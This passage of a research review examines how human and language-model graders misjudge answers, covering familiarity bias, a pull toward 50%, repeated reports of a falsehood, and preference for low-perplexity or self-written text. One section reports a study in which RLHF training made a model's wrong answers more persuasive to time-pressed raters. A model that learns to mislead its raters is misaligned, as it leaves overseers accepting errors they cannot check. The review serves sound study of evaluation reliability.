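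The wording of the question also matters. In two of the studies, Fox and Levav asked some people which event was *less* likely. They tended to choose the unfamiliar event, showing the same bias as people asked which was more likely. Suppose a developer wants experts to check the most doubtful answers first. Graders will probably pick too many answers on unfamiliar topics if asked which of two answers is less likely to be true, and too many on familiar topics if asked which is more likely to be false, although the two questions are logically equivalent. The difference may be smaller in practice because, as Fox and Levav point out, people may mentally rephrase an awkward question in a more natural form.

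The bias should largely cancel when a grader compares two answers to the same question, as should a general readiness to say "true". Fox and Levav show that if support for and support against add up to the same total for both claims, the weights don't affect which one people choose. But answers to the same question can differ in familiarity. If one answer credits an invention to Leonardo da Vinci and the other to an obscure clockmaker, a grader will probably know far more about Leonardo, including reasons he could and couldn't have invented it.

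Grading answers separately may also reduce the bias. In the election study, the familiarity gap was 40 percentage points when people chose the more likely event, but only 9 points when they gave probabilities. But Fox and Levav did not test true-or-false verdicts. Such a verdict doesn't require a comparison with another topic, but it doesn't require a probability either, so a hurried grader could still reach it by looking only for evidence in favour.

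### A pull towards 50%

Ignorance could also produce the opposite bias. Fox and Rottenstreich (2003) argued in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* that people's probabilities lean towards the *ignorance prior*, an equal share for each possibility they consider. If a grader considers only whether a claim is true or false, the ignorance prior is 50%. Graders who know little about a topic should stay closer to 50%, because they have less reason to move away from it.

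One simple way to express this is

reported probability = (1 − w) × p + w × 0.5

where p is the probability that the evidence alone would suggest to the grader and w is the strength of the pull. Suppose w is 0.2 on familiar topics and 0.6 on unfamiliar ones. When the evidence suggests 90%, the grader reports 82% for a familiar claim and 66% for an unfamiliar one. When it suggests 10%, the grader reports 18% and 34%. The familiar claim therefore seems more likely when the evidence favours both claims, but the unfamiliar one seems more likely when the evidence is against both.

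On this account, the pull toward 50% can make grades on unfamiliar topics harsher or more generous, depending on the grader's threshold. A grader who accepts anything above 50% would give the same verdicts with or without the pull. A strict grader who requires 70% would accept the well-supported familiar claim but reject the equally well-supported unfamiliar one. A lenient grader who requires only 30% would reject the poorly supported familiar claim but accept its unfamiliar counterpart.

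Random memory errors could cause a similar pull. *Surprisingly Rational* (Costello and Watts, 2012) proposes that people estimate a probability by counting remembered cases, with a small chance d of misreading each one. Their average estimate is then (1 − 2d)p + d, which is the formula above with w = 2d. The same errors can explain unpacking, because each extra item on a list adds d to the total on average. To produce the 11-point rise for natural causes, d would have to be 5.5%. Random error doesn't explain why adding untypical examples lowered the estimate for death from disease.

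The pull towards 50% cannot by itself explain Fox and Levav's main result. If a claim moves from 90% to 66%, its negation moves from 10% to 34%, and the two still add up to 100%. So the pull alone cannot make people choose the same topic both when asked which event is more likely to happen and when asked which is more likely not to happen. But it could help explain the probabilities in the college basketball study. Students who knew that Georgia Tech was the underdog could give it a low probability, while those who knew nothing about the Washington teams had little reason to move far from 50%.

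### How strong is the pull?

The ignorance prior depends on how many possibilities people have in mind. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found that people's probabilities were biased towards an equal split among the events the question listed. In one of their studies, which Benjamin describes, business students estimated the chance that Wharton would come first in the next ranking of business schools. The median estimate was 30% when the question listed five schools and "none of the above" separately, and 60% when it grouped all the alternatives to Wharton together. Similarly, a grader might start near 50% when marking one unfamiliar answer true or false, but near 20% when choosing among five rival answers.

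Fox and Rottenstreich changed the number of possibilities a question suggests by changing only its wording. Asking whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week suggests two possibilities, so answers should move towards 1/2. Asking whether the hottest day of the week will be Sunday suggests seven, so answers should move towards 1/7.

Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, repeated four of the original studies with 603 Americans. The median probability for Sunday was 24% with the first wording and 15% with the second. A question about a job applicant produced a larger difference, 70% versus 50%, even though participants had read part of a recommendation letter, so having some relevant information evidently doesn't remove the effect. The wording shifted answers in the expected direction on four of five probability questions,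 though for one of the four the result depended on the statistical test. The effects were weaker than in the original studies.

In Ding and Feldman's study, the wording made no clear difference when people chose between a sure $10 and a $50 prize that depended on a share price. With one wording, 21% chose the risky prize, and with the other, 24% did, compared with 23% and 11% in the original study. The original result was only just significant, and some of the original participants could win real money, but none of Ding and Feldman's could.

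These results support a modest pull toward 50%, but they don't show that people give unfamiliar claims a probability of 50%. Even when the wording suggested two possibilities, only 19% of Ding and Feldman's participants gave Sunday a probability within 5 points of 50%. The experiments also varied the wording of a question, not how well people knew its subject, so they didn't test whether the pull is stronger on unfamiliar topics, though that is a reasonable inference.

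### Are language models' probabilities coherent?

A model grader can also report a probability instead of a verdict. Its probabilities would be incoherent if it gave a claim 70% and its negation 50%. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two versions of LLaMA-2 on 24 pairs of events about English weather and world affairs. They asked for the probabilities of single events and of combinations, then checked whether the answers were consistent. For instance, the probability of a rainy day plus the probability of a cold day without rain should equal the probability of a day that is rainy or cold.

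All four models gave incoherent answers, and their errors followed the same pattern as people's. The larger models came closer to coherence. When Zhu and Griffiths turned up the randomness of the output and repeated a question, the answers varied, most of all for probabilities near the middle of the scale.

Zhu and Griffiths explain the pattern with a model in which each answer combines a few samples of evidence with a prior expectation centred on 50%. On average this again gives the formula for the pull, with a larger w when there are fewer samples. In the weather example, the pull adds w/2 to each of the two probabilities that make up the total, but only w/2 to the probability of "rainy or cold", so the parts add up to w/2 too much. A claim and its negation still add up to 100% on average, so a language model could fail their test and pass the simpler test of whether those two probabilities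 add up to 100%. They did not test this directly by asking for the probability of a single event and of its negation.

Newer models seem fairly consistent in how they use probability words. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to put numbers on such words. The models' numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" added up to about 96 on average, compared with 85 in earlier studies of people. For "probable" and "improbable", the totals were 91 for models and 84 for people. The words were not attached to any claim, so these results don't show how models apply them to claims. A model could use "likely" and "unlikely" as near-perfect opposites and still call both a familiar claim and its negation likely. To detect this, an investigator would have to ask about both a claim and its negation, on familiar and unfamiliar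 subjects.

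## Human raters checking AI answers inside and outside their knowledge

Unlike a trivia statement, an AI answer usually comes with an explanation, supporting details and a confident tone, whether or not it is correct. Raters who don't know the subject may treat these features as evidence that the answer is correct. Those who know the subject could check the answer against their own knowledge, but may not bother if it sounds right.

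Both habits lead to false acceptances, but detecting each one takes a different experiment. To see whether outsiders rely on presentation, an experimenter can make answers longer or more confident without making them more accurate. An experimenter can test whether insiders skip the check by planting errors in answers about the raters' own subject and comparing the raters' verdicts on those answers with their verdicts on other subjects. No known study from 2025 or 2026 both records how familiar raters were with each topic and reports false acceptances separately from false rejections, though several come close.

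### Length, polish and confident wording

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people read language models' explanations of their answers and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Most participants had no expertise in the subjects. The models were right on 50% to 63% of the questions, and people tended to overestimate their accuracy. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length didn't improve accuracy. When the researchers matched the certainty expressed in each explanation to the probability the model assigned to its answer, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

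This design can detect both leniency and poor discrimination among outsiders, but it can't show what insiders would have done. The models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, are also old now. *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026), a more recent survey, found that tone made little difference to how people judged medical advice. People generally thought the chatbot sounded confident, even when its wording was tentative.

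Training on human approval can make the outsider's problem worse. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Their raters typically had 3 to 10 minutes to judge answers to reading questions or programming problems. The training didn't make the model better at either task, but it made its wrong answers more convincing. The raters' false acceptance rate rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming problems. The raters may have been in much the same position as outsiders, because they didn't have time to check everything. Without knowing how often they accepted correct answers, we can't tell whether they became more lenient or worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

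Small errors are especially hard to notice. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me if You Search*, generated a correct, a slightly wrong and a badly wrong answer to each of 54 questions and had 560 Americans rate some of them for accuracy on a scale of 1 to 5. Among those who saw no search results, correct answers averaged 3.98, slightly wrong ones 3.66 and badly wrong ones 3.01, about the middle of the scale. A small error lowered the average rating by only about a third of a point. These raters were least confident about the slightly wrong answers, so some may have sensed a problem without lowering their ratings much.

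Because all three versions answered the same questions, differences between topics can't explain the result. But Nahar and colleagues left out obscure topics and didn't measure familiarity, so their experiment can't show whether raters who know a topic make different mistakes from those who don't.

Interviews and surveys give some idea of what people look for when they check AI answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants thought aloud as they answered questions with ChatGPT's help. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and participants' final answers agreed with it in nine of them. They mentioned explanations, sources and inconsistencies as reasons for relying on it or not. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 58% of the users who had noticed a model making something up said they recognized it by the poor quality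 of the content. People who depend on that sign will tend to miss well-written false answers.

### Medical advice with known errors

An earlier study, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), found that lay readers considered even low-accuracy AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as doctors' answers. Denecke and Gabarron's results are more encouraging. Their 115 participants judged ten accurate and five inaccurate chatbot replies about five health problems. They agreed that the advice was accurate in 75% of judgments of accurate replies and 23% of judgments of inaccurate ones.

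If we count only agreement as acceptance, d′ is 1.43 and c is +0.04, so these raters were neither lenient nor strict. But they chose "neutral" for about a fifth of the inaccurate replies. If we also count "neutral" as acceptance, the false acceptance rate rises to 42% and c falls to −0.45. When a survey has a neutral option, how lenient people appear can therefore depend on how the analyst counts neutral answers.

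The published counts also allow a comparison between health problems:

| Health problem | Accurate replies accepted | Inaccurate replies accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | 83% | 27% |
| Rash | 76% | 22% |
| Headache with visual disturbance | 75% | 36% |
| Heartburn | 74% | 11% |
| Child with high fever | 68% | 17% |

Heartburn is probably more familiar to most people than a headache with visual disturbance. Participants accepted accurate advice about the two problems equally often, but they accepted inaccurate advice much less often when it was about heartburn. Familiarity may have helped them tell accurate advice from inaccurate advice. But there was only one inaccurate reply for each problem, so the error about heartburn may just have been more obvious.

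Denecke and Gabarron found no significant link between people's trust in the advice and their confidence in understanding health information. This is weak evidence that knowledge makes no difference, because about 95% of participants were at least somewhat confident, which left little variation to study. In addition, the analysis tested only whether confident people trusted the advice more overall, not whether they were better at telling accurate advice from inaccurate advice. The researchers decided which replies were accurate without a clinician's review.

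### Errors in a specialist's own field

Specialists can also miss errors in their own field. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD students to check claims in long AI-written reports on scientific questions. Each student had published in the field, had written the questions, and chose the reports they felt most confident checking. The researchers already knew the correct verdict on 143 of the claims. They had created 120 of these as false claims by altering sentences from the reports, for example by reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualification. The students knew there were hidden tests they had to pass to get full pay.

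Working alone, the specialists judged only 60.8% of the known claims correctly, whereas rejecting every claim would have scored 84%. If Huang and colleagues counted each verdict simply as "supported" or "unsupported", the specialists made 56 mistakes. At most 23 of these can have been rejections of true claims, so the specialists accepted between 33 and 56 of the 120 false claims, a false acceptance rate of 27.5% to 47%.

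This result is consistent with specialists skipping checks when a claim sounds right, because the altered sentences kept the field's usual language. But the claims were also difficult and could take hours to check, and in a pilot study the researchers saw attention decline over long sessions. Nobody from outside the field checked the same claims, so the experiment can't show that familiarity increased false acceptances.

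The pilot study suggested that outsiders would have done worse. Specialists in one branch of language-model research often worked more slowly and made more errors when they checked reports on a neighbouring branch. Senior academics, despite their broad expertise, often paid less attention to fine details than current PhD students. These academics may resemble half-informed raters who have forgotten the details of a subject. Huang and colleagues give no error rates for either group.

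In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), 171 neuroscientists tried to tell real research findings from altered versions and rated their own expertise on each item. Even among the responses in the top 20% for self-rated expertise, accuracy was only 66.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. The participants weren't grading AI answers, and because they chose between two versions of the same abstract, the study could test whether people judge more accurately within their expertise, but not whether they are more lenient there.

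### Comparing experts with other raters

Studies that compare experts with other raters usually report average ratings, and experts are stricter in some and more lenient in others. In *Efficacy of Large Language Models in Providing Evidence-Based Patient Education* (Bertin, Branchi and colleagues, 2025), four gastroenterologists and two dietitians rated three chatbots' answers about coeliac disease. On questions about diet, the dietitians, who presumably knew more about the subject, were stricter. Their average accuracy ratings for the three chatbots ranged from 3.1 to 3.5 out of 5, while the gastroenterologists' ranged from 4.2 to 4.6.

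In *When AI speaks like a specialist*, specialists in inflammatory bowel disease rated answers about the disease as more accurate than other clinicians did, with an average of 4.44 compared with 3.96. These averages cover answers written by people as well as by ChatGPT.

Both results could occur because experts are better graders. Suppose experts accept 95% of true answers and 10% of false ones, while other raters accept 75% and 30%. If 90% of the answers are true, experts accept 86.5% of all answers and the others accept 70.5%. If only 30% are true, experts accept 35.5% and the others accept 43.5%. Experts seem more generous than the others in the first case and stricter in the second, even though they accept true and false answers at the same rates in both. Without an independent record of which answers are right, average ratings can't show whether either group is making mistakes.

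Bertin and colleagues also asked raters whether each answer contained misinformation. On the diet questions, the dietitians said yes in 37% of their evaluations and the gastroenterologists in 18%. The differences for individual chatbots weren't statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that the two professions were equally sensitive to misinformation. But with only two dietitians, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Across all the questions, the six experts agreed only slightly more than expected by chance about which answers contained misinformation, so their majority verdict would not have been a reliable answer key.

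Many comparisons of lay and expert opinion don't measure accuracy. In *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024), people who didn't know the source were more willing to act on a language model's legal advice than on lawyers' advice. This shows that the model's advice appealed to them, but they could have been right to prefer it.

### Raters who have seen a model's verdict

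Showing raters a model's verdict may not make up for gaps in their knowledge. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) tested this with political news headlines. The model correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but its fact checks didn't significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, while fact checks written by people did. When the model wrongly labelled a true headline false, people believed the headline less, and when it was unsure about a false headline, they believed it more.

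That model is several generations old, and specialists have since made better use of model verdicts. Huang and colleagues' specialists first judged the claims alone, then saw an AI system's verdicts and reasons and could revise their own verdicts. Their accuracy rose from 60.8% to 80.4%. They corrected their verdicts on 32 of the 40 claims that only the system had judged correctly, and switched to the wrong verdict on just 4 of the 23 that only they had judged correctly. After two more rounds with stronger systems, their accuracy reached 90.9%.

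Some of this gain could have come from rechecking the same claims. But in the first of these rounds, the specialists corrected none of the 16 claims that both they and the system had misjudged. Those claims may have been harder, but the result suggests that rechecking helped little unless the system pointed out the error.

Raters who review a model's work don't always act on its mistakes. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed a model's ratings of teaching videos, which judged quality rather than truth. They caught 44% of the errors the researchers had planted and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. But they made revisions in only 21% of cases where the model was wrong, hardly more often than when it was right (17%).

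Seeing a model's verdict can make a rater more accurate but less useful as a check on the model. Suppose a rater working alone accepts 30% of false claims, a model accepts 20%, and their errors are independent. Both will accept 6% of false claims. If the rater copies the model's verdict half the time, the rater will accept only 25% of false claims, but the share that both accept will rise to 13%. If the model is more lenient on familiar topics, the rater will pick up some of that leniency. Developers who want to use human verdicts to measure a model's bias therefore need to collect them before the raters see the model's verdicts.

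## Repeated and familiar-sounding text shown to model graders

A language model normally retains nothing from one conversation to the next, but a model grader's prompt can still contain the same claim many times. Several answers may make the same mistake, or several search results may repeat the same claim. Researchers have therefore looked for an illusory truth effect in models by repeating claims inside the prompt.

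### A truth effect in an older model

In *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023) gave the same task to 1,000 people and 1,000 simulated participants, each a fresh run of OpenAI's now-retired text-davinci-003. Each participant rated 32 statements for truth, interest, importance or cheerfulness, then rated a second set of 32, half of which had appeared in the first. The researchers listed the model's earlier ratings in the second prompt as a substitute for memory.

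If a statement sat at the midpoint of the six-point truth scale when new, the model rated it 0.54 points higher when it had appeared before, and people rated it 0.26 points higher. Neither gave repeated statements higher marks for interest, importance or cheerfulness. The rise in truth ratings was larger for statements that had seemed less true. With r as the average rating of a new statement, Griffin and colleagues described the pattern as

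rating when repeated = r + offset + tilt × (r − 3.5)

The model's offset was 0.54 and its tilt −0.18. A statement that averaged 2 when new therefore gained 0.81 points from repetition, and one that averaged 5 gained 0.27.

The effect disappeared when participants had already rated the statement for truth the first time. A simple explanation for the model's result is that it could copy the earlier rating from its prompt. Rating truth the first time is the closest condition to grading, because a grader judges truth from the first encounter. The result therefore gives some reason to expect less leniency from a grader who marks the same error in several answers. But the model's confidence interval ran from −0.36 to +0.44, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Also, students' ratings rose in the original 1977 experiment even though they rated truth on every occasion.

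The model also misjudged some plain falsehoods. It gave "Spiders have exactly six legs" an average rating of 6.0, the top of the scale, while people gave it 2.0.

### Five news feeds

Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, tested four small models with 100 statements from Griffin and colleagues. They told each model to act as a user of X and showed it five news feeds in turn, each with four posts. One statement appeared in all five feeds, and the other 15 posts appeared once each. After each feed, the model decided whether to share, comment on or ignore each post. Then, in the same conversation, it rated the repeated statement and three new ones on a scale from 1 to 7.

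The model rated statements for truth in some conversations and for importance, interest or cheerfulness in others. These other ratings serve as controls. People often come to like things more just from seeing them repeatedly, which psychologists call the *mere exposure effect*. A model with a similar bias would rate a repeated statement as truer, but also as more important and more interesting. If the truth rating rises more than the others, repetition has affected judgments of truth in particular.

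The table shows how much repetition changed the average rating.

| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Cheerfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Bouleimen and colleagues conclude that Gemma shows a genuine illusory truth effect because repetition raised its truth ratings more than its other ratings. But Gemma also rated repeated statements as more important and more cheerful, and the sizes of these increases are hard to compare because a point may not mean the same thing on each scale. Qwen's importance ratings rose even more than its truth ratings, which looks like a mere exposure effect. Llama's truth ratings rose slightly, by 0.097 points, while its other ratings fell.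 GPT-5-nano's truth ratings didn't change reliably.

Whether a rise is specific to truth matters little for a truthfulness score. A one-point rise moves a statement from "uncertain" to "possibly true", and a grader with Qwen's general bias would make that error just as often as one with Gemma's.

Bouleimen and colleagues ran every conversation three times and got practically identical ratings each time, so the experiment's 336,000 ratings hold much less information than the same number of independent ratings would. Their main analysis nevertheless counted every run. This matters most for the small rise in Llama's ratings, which had a t value of 3.5. Counting each set of three runs once would cut that to about 2.0, barely above the usual threshold for significance. A separate analysis, which used one average per statement, found a rise of about 0.26 points for statements Llama had rated at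 the midpoint when new. So there may be a real effect on claims of uncertain truth, even if the average over all statements is close to zero.

Ratings also depended on the surrounding posts. Differences between sets of posts accounted for 25% of the variation in ratings, about as much as differences between statements (24%). Repetition, the choice of model and the quality being rated together accounted for only 6%. If graders behave similarly, their rating of an answer could depend on which other answers are in the same prompt.

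These models weren't working as graders, though. In one conversation that Bouleimen and colleagues published, the model shared the repeated statement in the last two feeds before rating it. A model that has just shared a claim may rate it as true to stay consistent. The main results also pool the 65 false statements with 25 true ones and 10 matters of opinion, so they don't show whether repetition raised the hit rate and the false acceptance rate equally.

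### Many reports of one falsehood

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, came closer to grading by asking four models to label claims true or false. The claims were about invented people, for example where one of them was born. The researchers had decided which claims were true, so no model could know. Each prompt contained a claim and one or more news reports that stated it. The reports had identical text but came from different invented outlets.

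Without a report, the models accepted at most 1% of the 80 false claims. The table shows how many they accepted as the number of copies increased.

| Model | 1 report | 3 copies | 5 copies | 10 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 55% | 44% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 78% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 86% | 85% |

Llama and phi4 accepted claims much more often with three reports than with one. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted almost any single report, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rise from 64% to 76% wasn't statistically significant. The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, so d′ was close to 0 and repetition changed only leniency. From one report to three, c fell from +0.81 to −1.28 for phi4 and from +1.55 to −0.55 for Llama.

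Llama and phi4 then accepted the claims less often as the number of copies grew to ten. Some of phi4's answers ran past the length limit before reaching a verdict, and Metales and colleagues counted these as rejections. Leaving them out raises phi4's acceptance rate for ten copies from 50% to 61%, which is still well below 90%. Prompt length doesn't explain the drop either, because phi4 accepted 93% of the claims when three copies appeared among seven unrelated reports.

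### When another report is evidence

It can be reasonable to believe a claim more after reading more reports of it. Suppose a reporter is three times as likely to publish a claim if it is true as if it is false, and the grader starts with even odds. One report raises the odds to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. If two more reporters investigate separately and publish the same claim, each report triples the odds again, bringing them to 27 to 1, or about 96%.

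Now suppose two other newspapers reprint the first story without checking it. They would have done so whether the claim was true or false, so their reprints multiply the odds by 1 and the probability stays at 75%. A grader that counts the three stories as independent reports would wrongly arrive at 96%.

Many real cases lie in between. If editors drop some of the stories they doubt, they might reprint 60% of true stories and 50% of false ones. Each reprint multiplies the odds that a story is true by 1.2, so two reprints raise the probability from 75% to 81%. Separate investigations can also be weaker evidence than they seem, because reporters who rely on the same faulty document will make the same mistake. Metales and colleagues point out that even the number of independent reports does not determine whether a story is true.

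Reporters who work separately almost never write the same sentences, so identical wording strongly suggests copying. Three identical reports should therefore have persuaded the models only slightly more than one did. To find out what the models were responding to, Metales and colleagues varied the outlets, the wording and what they told the models about the source.

| Model | 1 report | 3 copies, 3 outlets | 3 copies, 1 outlet | 3 copies with a note that they share one source | 3 reports in different words |
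|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 0% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 62% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 61% | 0% | 100% |

Llama evidently reacted to the number of outlet names, because three copies from a single outlet did not make it more likely to accept a claim. It also accepted more claims after identical reports than after differently worded ones, even though identical wording suggests a shared source. Neither Llama nor phi4 changed its verdicts significantly when told in a note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story.

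Gemini 2.5 Pro did distinguish copies from differently worded reports, but it overreacted to the note that the reports were copies. If three copies count as one source, it should have accepted about 64% of the claims, as it did with one report. Instead it accepted none, and it also rejected all the true claims about invented people. It seems to have treated the note as a warning against the story. The opposite note, which falsely called the copies independent, didn't raise its acceptance. A mistaken note about copying could make a grader like this one reject a true claim, so developers who label sources for it need to label them accurately.

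Adding "unsure" as a third answer option helped only when there was one report. With that option, phi4 labeled 33% of the false claims true after one report and answered "unsure" for the rest, which was sensible given a single source. After three copies of the same report, it labeled 96% of the false claims true.

### Repetition against knowledge

Metales and colleagues also tested false claims that contradicted established facts. phi4 accepted 7% of these with no report and 24% after three copies of a report, whereas its acceptance of claims about invented people rose from at most 1% to 90%. Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 6% to 31% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 6% to 16%. The models' existing knowledge protected them considerably but not completely, much as in Fazio and colleagues' experiments on people. It also made the models reject genuine news. When an established fact had changed, phi4 accepted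 only 20% of the updates after three copies, about the same as for the falsehoods.

For a fixed number of copies, then, repetition should make a model most lenient on subjects it knows nothing about. This works against the idea that graders are more lenient on familiar topics. But in practice the number of copies varies. A mistake about the French Revolution may appear on dozens of websites, and a mistake about medieval Burgundy on only one. A grader that searches the web and counts pages could be too lenient about the Revolution just because more pages repeat the mistake. Which tendency is stronger will depend on the grader and what it finds.

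Copying is common enough to matter. In a sample of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019, Metales and colleagues' software matched 18.9% to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample left out most of the collection, including many matching articles. The copies included agency stories, articles shared between newspapers with the same owner, and articles sold to several outlets.

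### Removing the copies

One remedy is to show the grader only the earliest report from each group of copies. Metales and colleagues simulated a stream of news in which each lie had one original report and ten copies. Compared with showing all the reports, this remedy reduced the share of lies the four models accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points, and the share of true claims they accepted by at most 4.2 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash benefited least, since it accepted most single reports anyway.

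The simplest version of this remedy fails when the text has been reworded. Software that compares strings of words found none of the 200 articles rewritten by phi4, and none of those rewritten by Llama or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Metales and colleagues therefore checked whether a later report added new names, dates and figures, as independent reporting usually does. This check caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged 1 of 100 independent reports. It caught only 17% of the stories that journalists had adapted from a shared source, because journalists tend to add details of their own.

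The researchers then inserted claims into real articles and ran both checks. phi4's acceptance of reworded lies fell from 67% to 14%, or to 34% when the rewriting model had also invented new details. Llama's acceptance of lies fell by similar amounts, but its acceptance of true claims also fell by 10 percentage points, because repetition had been raising its acceptance of those too. Neither check helps when two sources state the same lie without copying each other.

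### Perplexity

A model finds a repeated sentence easy to predict, because it can copy from earlier in the prompt. Some sentences are easy to predict the first time, because they use common words in a common order. Perplexity measures both kinds of ease. If a model gives the n words of a text the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, each in light of the words before it, then

perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

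Suppose a model gives the three words of an answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had to choose among four equally likely words at each step. If someone rewrites the answer in rarer words, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, the perplexity rises to 10. (Real models predict tokens, which are often parts of words, but the calculation is the same.)

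A text's perplexity depends on the facts a model has learned as well as on how familiar the wording is. A model that has learned the capital of France will assign "Paris" a higher probability than "Lyon", so true answers can have lower perplexity because they are true. If a grader gives higher scores to text with low perplexity, those scores may reflect learned facts and not just a familiar style. Researchers need an outside standard, such as human verdicts or a list of correct answers, to distinguish the two.

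### Do model graders favour text that is easy to predict?

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) compared models' choices with those of people on Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask a question, read two models' answers and pick the better one. The researchers had models choose between the same answers and sorted the pairs by the difference in perplexity. Most of the six models they first analysed clearly preferred the answer with lower perplexity, and four of them did so more strongly than people. The same was true of the Llama 2 and Llama 3 models they added later.

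Wataoka and colleagues tried to explain why model graders favour their own answers. In most of the models, the preference for low-perplexity answers was about equally strong whether or not one of the answers was the grader's own. The researchers conclude that graders favour their own answers because those answers have low perplexity for the grader, not because the grader wrote them.

GPT-4 had the largest preference for its own answers, but it is missing from this analysis because the researchers couldn't obtain its perplexities. It agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they had preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they had preferred the other answer. Wataoka and colleagues measure the bias as the difference between these rates, 52 points.

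That figure may exaggerate the problem. People had preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of the 2,238 pairs, or 88%. When two answers are hard to separate, a grader will agree with people most often by favouring the kind that usually wins, which here was GPT-4's. Even a grader with no bias towards its own text could therefore make more mistakes in GPT-4's favour than against it.

### Separating preference from quality

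Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, tried to account for answer quality by measuring how much more often a grader chose its own answers than the combined verdict of three other models did. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answers over Llama-3.1-70B's 52.3% of the time, less often than the three other models did (54.5%), so by this measure it slightly underrated its own answers. Comparing Qwen only with Llama, which chose Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time, would have suggested that Qwen was biased toward itself.

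Small models seemed far more biased than large ones. In pairs against Llama-3.1-70B's answers, the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, chose its own answers 41.7 points too often, compared with only 2.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter version. Much of this difference could be due to the smallest model's poor judgment. Its answers presumably lose almost every comparison with those of a model 140 times its size, so if it chose at random, it would pick its own answer half the time and its bias score would be close to 50 points, even with no preference for its own text.

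In a more telling experiment, Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite both answers in each pair in the same new style. The excess usually shrank, falling from 18.7 to 7.2 points for Llama-3.1-8B and from 3.3 to 1.4 for Llama-3.1-70B. Familiar wording therefore probably causes part of the preference, unless the rewriting also removed real differences in quality.

The graders and the three reference models could all favor text that is easy to predict, and the comparison would then miss this shared bias. On 100 pairs, the reference models' combined verdict agreed with people 74% of the time. One test used TruthfulQA, a set of questions on which many people hold false beliefs, and asked which answer was more truthful. Even there, Chen and colleagues used the models' combined verdict, not the known correct answers, as the standard.

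### A preference between languages

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, took multiple-choice questions in English and 14 other languages and paired the correct answer to each with a wrong one. They asked seven models, including GPT-5.1, to choose the better answer when one was in English and the other was in another language, and told the models to ignore the language.

Most of the models favoured answers in English. Zhou and colleagues measured this preference by subtracting a model's accuracy when the correct answer was in the other language from its accuracy when the correct answer was in English. For example, a model that chooses the English answer 90% of the time when it is correct and 30% of the time when it is wrong has accuracies of 90% and 70%, so its preference for English is 20 points. The preference was most consistent when the question was in English.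 When the question was in the other language, some models, such as M-Prometheus-14B, usually favoured answers in that language.

Low perplexity does not fully explain the models' preference for English, though English text is usually easier for them to predict. When Zhou and colleagues compared answers with the same difference in perplexity, a preference between languages remained. In M-Prometheus-14B's choices between English and Chinese, the correlation between perplexity and preference was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity can account for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in how strongly the model preferred one answer. Taking language into account improved the explanation most for languages with little training text, such as Yoruba.

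Perplexity may matter more than these figures suggest. To measure it, the researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite each answer in the grader's own style, and they couldn't check all the results by hand. Measurement errors weaken a correlation and leave more of the variation to be attributed to language. Models also split words into more tokens in some languages than in others, so two answers with the same perplexity per token may not be equally familiar.

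### From preferring an answer to accepting it

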